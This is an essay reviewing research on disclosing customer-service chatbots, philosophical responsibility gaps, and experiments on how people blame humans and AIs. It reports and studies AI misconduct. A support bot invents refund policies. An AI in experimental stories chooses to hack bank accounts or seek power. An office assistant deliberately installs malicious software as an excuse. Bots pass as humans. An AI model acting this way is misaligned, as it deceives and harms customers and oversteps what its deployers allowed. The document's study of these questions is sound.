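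These applicants knew what they were choosing, so the result is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to talking to machines. But it does not show that they trusted the AI more, because they could book an AI interview sooner and a person would still judge their answers.

Customers with a complaint or a delivery problem have been less welcoming of bots. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 support chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised an LLM agent that handled standard requests, and the others answered every chat themselves. In chats simple enough for the agent, customer ratings were 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale when the worker had the agent, but customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem within a week.

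The gap was larger in chats that the AI agent completed alone. Customers rated these 0.86 points lower than similar chats with a human, again with no detectable rise in repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues think the agent's style of communication probably caused the lower ratings. Ratings would also be lower if customers recognised the bot and resented it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it varied who answered, not what customers were told.

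When monitoring software detected that a customer was frustrated or doubtful, it called in the human supervisor. Customers rated these chats 0.93 points lower than similar chats handled by a human throughout, and the rate of repeat contact was six percentage points higher. The supervisors sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other chats they took over, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost. These customers got worse service, so their low ratings are not evidence of prejudice.

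This evidence does not show whether the disclosure penalty has shrunk since 2019. To test that, a company would have to use the same LLM agent for everyone and disclose it to only some customers, which neither experiment did. The interviews suggest that people accept a disclosed AI when it gets them something they want, and the Taobao ratings suggest that customers still care whether a human or an AI answers, even though the AI's language has improved. Disclosure put off most of the buyers in one of the two older experiments but none of the willing drivers in the other, so the purpose of a call may matter as much as the technology.

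### Prejudice or a reasonable refusal

Luo and colleagues interpret the lost sales as a bias against machines, since the bot was objectively competent. In Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don't reveal it's a chatbot* (2020), Luo traces people's wariness of robots to films such as *The Terminator*. The bias explanation fits the findings that customers thought less of the same bot once they knew what it was and that people with experience of AI reacted less strongly. However, experienced users may differ from others in age, income or interest in the product.

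"Competent" here means good at selling. The purchase rate does not show whether the product suited the buyers or whether they were glad a year later that they bought it. If some buyers who dealt with the undisclosed bot would have been better off declining, disclosure helped customers like them by reducing sales.

Customers could also have had a sensible reason to take a bot's call less seriously. Suppose a sale earns the company $40. If a worker's call costs $2, the company should call only people with at least a 5% chance of buying. If a bot's call costs 10 cents, the company can profitably call anyone with a chance above 0.25%. A worker's call is therefore some evidence that the company thinks the offer suits the customer, and a bot's call is much weaker evidence. This inference would have been wrong in Luo's experiment, which assigned customers to the bot at random, but the customers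 couldn't have known that.

Politeness may also matter. Many people find it awkward to cut off a human who is doing a job, and customers in Gnewuch's study made more effort when they knew employees were involved. Customers extend this courtesy to an undisclosed bot, but disclosure removes it. Some of the sales lost after disclosure may be ones that customers would have agreed to only because refusing a person felt rude.

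An AI label can reduce sales by making people trust what they read. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report an experiment with 152,634 shoppers on an Asian car-sales website between November 2024 and August 2025. About 22,000 shoppers saw a summary of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses and was labelled "AI-Generated". Another 22,000 or so saw the same kind of summary without a label. The group that saw the label made more requests to consult a dealer (2,164 compared with 1,752) but bought fewer cars (38 compared with 70).

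Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers thought an AI had systematically read many reviews, which made the strengths worth a closer look and the weaknesses too worrying to ignore at about $62,000. They did not measure trust directly, and the purchase figures are small. But when the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases (87 cars with it and 85 without), as their explanation would predict.

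Purchase data alone therefore cannot show whether customers refused the disclosed bot out of prejudice or good judgement, but later records would help. If customers of the undisclosed bot cancelled, complained or fell behind on payments more often than customers of human sellers, the bot had probably talked people into bad purchases. If they did not, and customers who refused the disclosed bot later bought the same product elsewhere on worse terms, prejudice would be the better explanation.

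### Why companies disclose late or faintly

If early disclosure has the effect that Luo and colleagues found, a bot that would make 100 sales without disclosure would make about 20 with it. A company that cares only about profit will then disclose only if it expects to lose more from concealment than the profit on those 80 sales, through damage to its reputation or, where the law requires disclosure, fines.

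Luo argues that bots cost almost nothing per call, so a company could charge customers less, a benefit that the sales figures don't measure. That would be a good reason to use bots, but it would justify hiding them only if customers would refuse a good offer if they knew about the bot. A company could also tell customers about both the bot and the discount.

In the four experiments of *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use* (2023), prospective customers judged an organisation less ethical if it did not disclose its chatbot. Employees who had to help with the deception were more inclined to leave, and recruiters offered them worse opportunities. But most of this harm affects a company only if outsiders learn what it did, while it gets the extra sales from concealment immediately.

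Companies can also disclose that a customer is dealing with a bot in ways that lose them little business. They can wait until after the purchase, use a vague title such as "intelligent customer service", or pair the disclosure with a voice that hesitates like a person's. *Estimating the Impact of "Humanizing" Customer Service Chatbots* found that humour, delays and other humanlike features made people more likely to complete the sale of their used clothes to a retailer. Features that make a bot harder to recognise can therefore benefit a company even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

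Early disclosure has some advantages for companies too. One of the studies that Gnewuch and colleagues review found that it lowers people's expectations of a chatbot, which makes the chatbot more likely to exceed them. Another found that customers feel fooled if they think they are talking to a human and then discover that it is a chatbot. *Feeling or thinking?* (He and Huang, 2026) cites research in which customers preferred disclosure before the conversation for services with a lot of personal contact and after it for services with little. In the paper's own experiment with 120 people, early disclosure made people less averse to a customer service bot that offered sympathy. These advantages are less useful to a company that sells by cold call than to one that wants customers to return.

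Explaining why a bot is being used might also reduce the drawbacks of disclosure for companies. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered plan to test this on 8,000 customers of a large technology company. An LLM agent would phone the customers to arrange appointments. For half of them, it would add a sentence explaining why an AI was calling, such as that it could offer an earlier appointment. The registration lists no results. If the explanation works, it will still matter whether the promised benefit is real.

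### Whether people notice, and whether reminders help

Companies and customers disagree about how often disclosure happens. Aissist, which sells AI for customer service, cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, while 22% of consumers said it does. Some companies may exaggerate, and some customers may miss or forget a sentence at the start of a call. The two groups may also have had different companies in mind, so the 59-point gap does not measure how often people overlook disclosures. People can also misremember in the other direction, as some participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment remembered a label they had never seen.

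New York and California now require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, mainly to prevent emotional dependence. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that these reminders will work. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion is software and become attached anyway, so they have no mistaken belief for a reminder to correct.

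The researchers also argue that reminders could increase attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them or gossip, and confiding in a companion tends to make people feel closer to it. Reminding lonely users that their only source of support is not a person could also add to their distress. In the most extreme case the researchers describe, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died expressed in their last message.

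This is an argument from related research, and nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that reminders cause such harm. It also applies mainly to people who knowingly chose a chatbot. Someone who has mistaken a sales bot for a clerk does not know what the companion user already knows, and would benefit from being told clearly at least once. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the two want researchers to find the best phrasing for reminders and test how they affect emotional dependence. They also want to know when a chatbot should withhold a reminder, for example while a user is describing their loneliness.

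## Philosophical accounts of who is responsible when an AI acts

A bot that gives a customer false information does the same damage whether or not the customer knows it is a bot. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether some human is always responsible for such damage. Most of them discuss cars, weapons and other machines that nobody mistakes for a person, so their arguments need some adjustment for cases where people cannot tell whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.

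### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines cause some harms for which no human is responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. A person who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
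3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, in response to surroundings that its manufacturer cannot predict.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough knowledge and control.
5. It would be unfair to hold any human responsible for those actions.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. Nobody programmed the lift to do this. It learns by trial and error, so its designers have to allow some errors. Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point". Much of the later dispute is about whether that responsibility is separate from responsibility for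 what the lift does.

Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some harms. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody blames the technician and society bears the loss. Learning machines are more troubling because people increasingly depend on them, so harms without a responsible human would become common.

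### Weapons, punishment and four kinds of gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less they control it. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, like an officer who fires long-range artillery. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a choice they did not make. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

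Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. This premise does not carry over to customer service, since a company may answer customers' questions even if some wrong answers will be nobody's fault.

For everyday harms, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates compensation from punishment. Compensation is the easier problem, since the law can make companies pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay. But people who suffer harm also look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment, and Danaher cites experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. Danaher adopts an account on which people deserve punishment only if they caused the harm intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence. So when a robot causes harm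 that its makers could not foresee, people will want to punish someone but find nobody who deserves it.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has conflated several kinds of responsibility, each of which AI can weaken. The examples in the table come from that paper.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can create a gap |
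|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a harm | No single person could have predicted or prevented an avoidable car crash |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's actions to other people | A doctor cannot explain a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to the public | A contractor will not reveal why its welfare software failed |
| Active responsibility | Recognising and acting on a duty to prevent harm | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effects on users' well-being are not her concern |

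Learning machines are only one cause of gaps in responsibility. A large bureaucracy can spread a decision over so many people that none of them is clearly to blame, and companies keep software secret to protect it from competitors. A customer can therefore face a gap in moral accountability even when a human answers the chat, if the human can see the software's decision but not the reasons for it.

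### Why critics think that someone is usually responsible

Köhler (2020), in *Responsible AI?*, argues that people can be responsible for what a machine does without controlling how it does it. Suppose Jackson orders a dog to destroy a neighbour's furniture. The dog decides how to tear it up, but Jackson is responsible for the damage because he set the goal. But if Smith hires Jones to service a car and Jones fails to do it, Jones is responsible because he can choose his own goals. Köhler argues that machines are like the dog, since they choose the means but people give them their tasks.

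The dog example proves less than Köhler needs, because Jackson wanted the furniture destroyed, whereas a company that uses a support bot usually wants correct answers. A closer comparison would be an owner who sends a dog to fetch the newspaper and learns that it has bitten the postman. That owner's responsibility depends on what they knew about the dog and what precautions they took.

Köhler and two colleagues have made an argument of this kind elsewhere. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) summarises them as arguing that familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. People are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk. Neither standard requires them to predict the particular harm.

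Suppose a company's bot handles 10,000 chats a month and makes a false promise in 2% of them. The company can expect about 200 false promises a month, even though it can't predict which customers will receive them. Suppose also that each one costs a customer $150, and that a monthly check costing $5,000 would prevent half of them. A company that skips the check is careless, because it saves $5,000 while its customers lose $15,000 that the check would have saved them.

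Matthias rejects statistical knowledge as an answer because knowing how well 97% of lifts work does not guarantee against errors. But people rarely demand that much foresight before they blame someone. For example, a driver who speeds past a school is at fault even without knowing which child will step into the road.

Even with the check, about 100 false promises remain. *The risks of autonomous machines* argues that such cases contain no responsibility gap either. Either nobody is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. On this view, the important question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, make a similar point about bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is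 to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI. Their objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2021 for errors that have become familiar. After cases such as Cursor's, in which a support bot invented a policy, a company can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen such an error.

Some critics think that AI harms have too many responsible people rather than too few, which Kiener calls "responsibility abundance" in *AI and Responsibility*. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow by looking for responsibility along the whole military chain of command instead of in a single officer. The developer who trained a model, the manager who bought it and the employee who wrote its instructions may likewise each be partly at fault for its false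 refund promise, though each can also blame the others.

People could also agree to be responsible even though they did nothing wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone who takes up a prestigious office could accept responsibility for a machine's future actions in exchange for the prestige. This would remove some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow, because the officer would have agreed to it. A hotel manager could likewise agree to answer for every promise in the hotel's support chat. The manager would then have to explain what went wrong and correct it, but the agreement would not make the manager guilty, so there would still be no one who deserves punishment.

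### What defenders of the gap can still say

On Danaher's account, ordinary negligence does not justify retributive punishment. The company that skipped the $5,000 check was careless, but perhaps not grossly so, in which case its negligence would not justify punishing it in this way.

The two sides disagree most about the remaining 100 false promises. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute to people and how much someone should bear according to strong intuitions. Critics can accept that the mismatch exists and conclude that the intuitions are wrong. Peter Königs similarly accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that these need be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, answers that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a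 calamity that bothers nobody.

Champagne's reply is about what the words mean and does not show that anyone is worse off. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give more substantial reasons for concern. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Gaps in culpability are therefore worrying even if other rules could solve part of the problem.

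Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that there is a new kind of responsibility gap, which concerns speech. Someone who promises to mow a neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour, who can demand an explanation if it does not happen. It is hard to see how something could be a promise if it put nobody under an obligation. When a chatbot makes a promise, many philosophers say that the people or company behind it have made the promise, with the chatbot as their proxy. Löhr accepts this for simple purchases. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology.

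Löhr imagines a future Alexa that spends a year adapting to its owner. Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, then fails to. Amazon finds no fault in the program and explains that Alexa is still learning. According to Löhr, no human or company has broken this promise. People must then either extend the idea of responsibility to such chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really make promises.

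Löhr's argument is weaker for support chats. The bot speaks for the company, and only the company can pay the refund, so the case resembles the chocolate order. If the model stays the same between updates, the company also cannot excuse the bot's errors by saying the bot is still getting to know the customer. The argument fits a personal assistant or companion better, because many of the promises such an AI makes have nothing to do with the company that sold it.

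According to *In the loop, out of sync*, even the firmest defenders of the responsibility gap admit that it depends on context and that "meaningful human control" can prevent it. Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed one version of this control, which has two requirements. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities, limits and likely effects. A support bot would meet both requirements if it never offered refunds that the rules forbid and a specific employee understood how it could fail.

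### The moral crumple zone

The desire to blame someone can also lead people to blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage of them. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots in an Air France accident and the safety driver of an Uber car.

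The same Uber accident, in which a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, is also a standard example of a responsibility gap. Löhr reports that many philosophers saw a gap because neither the driver nor Uber could have anticipated the accident and avoided it in any obvious way. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. If the driver could reasonably have prevented the death, there was no gap and the punishment may have been fair. If not, the driver was a moral crumple zone. The guilty plea alone doesn't show which is true, because a legal system can punish someone who lacked enough control.

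Support workers are at similar risk when they approve replies drafted by an AI or supervise an AI agent. Their name may be on a message they had only seconds to check. A customer who sees the name but not the software will naturally blame them.

Blame can also move from people to the machine. Many philosophers consider it absurd to blame a robot, but Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite experiments in which people do so, and warn that the humans responsible for the robot may escape blame as a result. For example, a manager who sets careless rules for a support bot has an incentive to blame the bot for the resulting mistakes.

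### A wrong promise from an unknown counterpart

Suppose a customer cancels a hotel room through a support chat, and "Maya" promises a $150 refund. The hotel's rules do not allow refunds in this case, and no money arrives. Maya may be an employee, a bot, or an employee who approves messages drafted by an AI.

| What happened | Who is at fault | Fitting criticism |
|---|---|---|
| An employee misread the rules | The employee, and perhaps whoever trained them | Carelessness |
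| An employee made a false promise to end the chat | The employee, and perhaps a manager who encouraged this | Bad faith |
| A bot invented a refund policy | People who chose, instructed or tested the bot badly | Faulty design or careless deployment |
| An employee had no time to check an AI's draft | Mainly the people who organised the work | Faulty design of the job |

Somebody is responsible in each of these four cases, so none contains a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, but the conversation looks the same to the customer in all of them. Löhr calls a gap "epistemic" if someone is responsible but people do not know who, and "metaphysical" if nobody is responsible or society still needs a new rule to make someone responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept is defective and proposes replacing it with "epistemic responsibility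 gaps" and "control misalignments".

Proving that the metaphysical gap is an illusion would not help Maya's customer much, because it would show that some person or group is at fault but not which one. *In the loop, out of sync* notes that sceptics can accept this difficulty, since it may be hard to find out who is to blame in a complex system even if someone always is. Knowing what Maya is would not close a metaphysical gap either. The customer could learn from a clear label that a bot made the promise, but everyone behind the bot might still have taken reasonable care.

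The customer could try to infer from the error whether Maya is human. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that humans answer correctly 80% of the time and AIs 60%, and that half the answers come from humans. Out of 1,000 answers, humans then give 100 wrong ones and AIs give 200, so a wrong answer lowers the chance that Maya is human from a half to a third. If half of the human errors are the employee's own fault, anger at Maya is justified in only one case in six, while a complaint to the hotel always reaches the right organisation.

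Not knowing whether Maya is a person or a bot also makes it hard for the customer to know which criticism is fair. A careless employee should have checked the promise, and one acting in bad faith knew it was false. If a bot made the promise, there may be no one in the conversation who was careless or dishonest, so the customer has to ask how the hotel chose and tested the bot. It would be unfair to accuse an employee of lying over an honest mistake, and useless to politely ask a bot with wrong instructions to be more careful.

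Suppose Maya then apologises. A sincere apology admits fault, expresses regret and commits the speaker to doing better. An employee can do all three, but a bot can produce the same sentence without regret, and if it keeps no record of the chat, it may make the same promise to the next guest. The volunteers in the romance-scam study took such apologies as a human explanation for a machine's errors. This mistake matters to other guests too, because an employee's slip may happen once, while a faulty bot may mislead hundreds of guests in the same way.

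Naming the deployer solves the most practical part of the problem. If the chat window shows which company runs the service and how to reach a person with authority, the customer knows where to ask for an explanation and the refund, even without knowing whether Maya is human. The company can also check its records to find out who or what wrote the message. If the company apologises, pays and fixes the cause, its apology has value even if Maya's had none.

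Knowing which company deployed Maya does not tell a customer whether Maya was human, so the customer is left unsure whether to resent her, forgive her or feel guilty about having shouted at her. This uncertainty also lets the company choose whichever explanation suits it. It can blame a new employee who never existed if customers forgive new employees more readily than bad bots, or blame the software if a software error sounds more innocent than dishonest sales targets. Customers can test such explanations only if they have reliable information about both the company and who or what they dealt with.

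### Dennett on counterfeit people

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (Dennett, 2023), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody should be free to make people unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. He called AI systems that can pass for real people online "counterfeit people" and described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", capable of destroying economies and human freedom (quoted in Daily Nous, *Dennett on AI*).

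Dennett's political argument starts from the claim that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Counterfeit people can misinform citizens, and they give the most powerful people, companies and governments a way to control those citizens. Consent based on such deception is no longer informed. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* explains that Dennett therefore wanted a total ban on creating counterfeit people. Aether Mug's *What's the Deal With Counterfeit People?* quotes his hope that executives and technicians would risk life in prison and billions in restitution.

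As with counterfeit money, the harm could spread beyond the people who are fooled. Once forged notes are common, shopkeepers also hesitate over real ones. In the same way, customers doubt real people when they accuse human call-centre workers of being bots.

Dennett's proposal also avoids much of the dispute about responsibility gaps, because it punishes people for making the counterfeit, not for what the counterfeit later does. The hotel may have been unable to predict that its bot would promise a refund, but it chose to call the bot Maya and let it talk like an employee, so it could have foreseen that customers would mistake the bot for a human.

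Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* describes Dennett's use of the term "counterfeit" as surprising. Dennett had long argued against the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious humans but have no consciousness. In his view, if no observation could distinguish a zombie from a conscious human, there is no real difference. Calling a perfect imitation of a person "counterfeit" seems to bring back the hidden difference he had rejected.

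This objection weakens the case for the word "counterfeit" more than it weakens the argument. Current chatbots are imperfect imitations. They can pass as human in a short chat, but a longer investigation would reveal many differences. Also, a banknote that matches a real one exactly is still counterfeit if a forger printed it. Similarly, Maya could be counterfeit, whatever happens inside the software, because there is no employee called Maya whom the customer could find and question.

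The ban's breadth is harder to defend. Philosophical Disquisitions takes Dennett's target to be fake, person-like AI systems, whether or not they imitate a particular individual. If that includes systems that openly identify themselves as AI, the ban could cover the Korean applicant's assistant even though it deceived nobody. The argument from informed consent supports punishing companies that pass bots off as people, but it gives much less reason to punish companies that disclose that their humanlike bots are AI.

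## Experiments on how people and mock jurors assign blame

Psychologists have measured how people blame humans and AIs, usually by having participants read a short story in which one or the other does something wrong and then rate how much each party is at fault. In almost all of these experiments, participants know which agent is the AI, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people assign blame when they cannot tell.

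### Four questions behind a judgement of blame

In 2014 the psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed the Path Model of Blame, which describes how people assign blame for a harm. In the model, people consider whether someone caused the harm and whether that person meant to. If the harm was unintended, blame depends on whether the person should have prevented it (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity).

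Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, turned these questions into a ranking for a study of mock jurors, people who act as a jury in an experiment. A party that did not cause the harm ranks 0. A party that caused it unintentionally ranks 1, and moves up one rank if it was obliged to prevent the harm and another if it was able to. A party that caused the harm on purpose ranks 4.

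We can apply the ranking to Maya, the hotel support chat that promised a $150 refund against the hotel's rules. Suppose Maya is a bot and the hotel has already had complaints about the bot's false promises. The software supplier warned the hotel about such errors, and only the hotel can change the bot's instructions.

| Party | Helped cause the loss | Meant to | Should have prevented it | Could have prevented it | Rank |
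|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Guest, who relied on the promise | Yes | No | No | Yes, by looking up the rules | 2 |
| Software supplier | Yes | No | No, it gave a warning | No | 1 |

If a manager had told the bot to promise refunds just to end chats, the hotel would rank 4.

The mock jurors' judgements fitted the order of such a ranking fairly well. When two parties had caused a harm unintentionally and differed in rank, jurors gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. The ranking was much worse at predicting how much fault each party received. Two parties with identical answers to all four questions received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

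The table has no row for the bot because the ranking covers only people and companies. Anyone who asks the same questions about the bot has to decide whether software can intend to do something or have a duty to prevent it. Much of the research on blaming AI studies how people decide this.

### The same wrong by a human and by an AI

Stuart and Kneer had 513 Americans read about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant was told that Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot that makes its own decisions. The story also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill or nobody did because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

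Participants rated Jarvis's blame from 1 to 7. The effect of Jarvis's knowledge on these ratings was nearly six times as large as the effect of what kind of agent Jarvis was (effect sizes of 0.219 and 0.038). Participants also meant it literally when they said that the robot knew. They did not prefer weaker wordings, such as "knew" in quotation marks, when the researchers offered them.

Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the firm, especially when people fell ill. They blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people fell ill than when nobody was harmed, the opposite of the usual pattern for humans. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm is real, people sense that blaming a robot would let the responsible humans escape blame. That is plausible, but participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment cannot show whether they shifted blame to anyone else.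 The drop was also barely significant (*p* = 0.047), and the matching drop for a robot that did not know about the pollution was not significant.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which a human and a machine acted independently in the same story. The 628 participants judged cases from automated driving, medicine and the military. They blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines about equally for it. In the third study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was the machine.

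Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a larger difference between humans and AI. In their stories, one party gives an instruction and the other hacks bank accounts. The instruction is either to hack or only to make money, in which case the second party chooses the crime. The researchers first had a human instruct an AI, then swapped the roles. Participants rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

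| Role in the story | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks because ordered to | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack | 94 | 74 |

Within a story, blame depended on who chose the crime. When a human user ordered the hacking, participants blamed the user far more than the AI (87 versus 47). When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more than the user (74 versus 50). Blame hardly changed when the AI had still more independence and set its own goal of gaining power.

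In every role, though, a human got more blame than an AI. The gap was widest, at 40 points, for the party that hacked on orders. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that people see a human who obeys an order as sharing the intention behind it, because a human can refuse, but see an AI that obeys as only a tool. This helps explain why Meier and colleagues, whose machines all acted on their own, found no such gap. It doesn't fully account for the difference between the studies, since a 20-point gap remained when the AI itself chose the crime. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the human and AI versions of each role came from separate experiments, and participants in the second were on average seven years older.

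Anger seems to follow a similar pattern. In *Blame games*, an experiment with 250 people, errors by a human provoked stronger negative emotions than errors by an AI, whether the error was mild or severe. But Stuart and Kneer cite two studies in which participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same accidents. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made a mistake, and people blamed the automated driver less. No general rule that people go easier or harder on AI fits all of these results.

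A support bot that invents a refund policy most resembles the AI in Carro and Lagnado's stories that chose to hack. The company gave the bot a harmless goal, such as settling complaints, and the bot found an improper way to reach it. But the human in those stories is an ordinary user, not the company that deployed the AI.

Two experiments in the same paper added more parties. In the first, the developer had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants held the developer responsible and blamed the user less than before, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This is some evidence against the worry that blaming an AI leads people to excuse its makers. In the second, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Blame on the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, even though the user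 had done the same thing and participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. A company that describes its support system as a chain of separate products might also receive less blame, although nobody has tested that.

### Names, hobbies and the company's share

Companies often give their bots human names and manners. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested whether people blame an AI more, and the humans involved less, when they see it as having a humanlike mind. The data come from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

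In the first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how far the AI had mental abilities such as planning and feeling emotions. Each extra point on that scale was associated with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI and three fewer for the company. This is only a correlation, because participants formed their own impressions of the AI.

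The second study changed the AI's description. One group read about an algorithm that decided the order in which hospital staff got COVID-19 vaccines. Another read about the same decision made by "Tay", an AI described as a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. This time the 163 participants rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone as much as they liked. They blamed Tay more than the plain algorithm, by about two-thirds of a point out of seven, but they did not blame the company or anyone else less.

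In the third study, an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old, and 101 people again divided 100% of the responsibility. When the AI was presented as "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist, people assigned more responsibility to it and less to the company. Both results depend on one-sided tests (*p* = 0.04 and 0.045), which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided tests would have given about 0.09 for each, which is not statistically significant.

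In all three studies, the humanlike AI drew more blame, but the company received less blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total. The AI's extra share then had to come from another party. Participants could have taken it from the programmer instead of the company, so the format alone does not explain the result, but the result also does not show that people thought better of the company. An angry customer can blame both the bot and the hotel in full, as in the second study, whereas dividing a total is closer to what a jury does. Even in the third study, the company got more blame than Tony.

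Wording may have a similar but weaker effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a home cure. In the other, Dr. A.I. was a product a company had designed, and a recommendation "was generated by" it.

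Average responsibility for the AI was almost identical in the two versions (50 and 49 out of 100). An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text described it as acting. Petersen and Almor also report that this wording reduced the company's responsibility, but the company's raw average was slightly higher with it (72, compared with 69). The reported reduction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

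Experience with AI made a clearer difference. The quarter of students with the least experience gave AI an average blame rating of 60, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. If that holds elsewhere, people may blame bots less as they get used to them.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) measured how much people blamed an AI, its developer and its user. Explaining how the AI reached its decision did not by itself increase blame for any of the three.

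### One bot's wrong and the reputation of the rest

After a bad experience with one clerk or bot, people may expect the same of others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports an experiment in which some participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and whose colleagues got into trouble for the disruption. A comparison group read about an assistant that installed ordinary software. All participants then rated how likely the assistant and others like it were to act wrongly in various ways.

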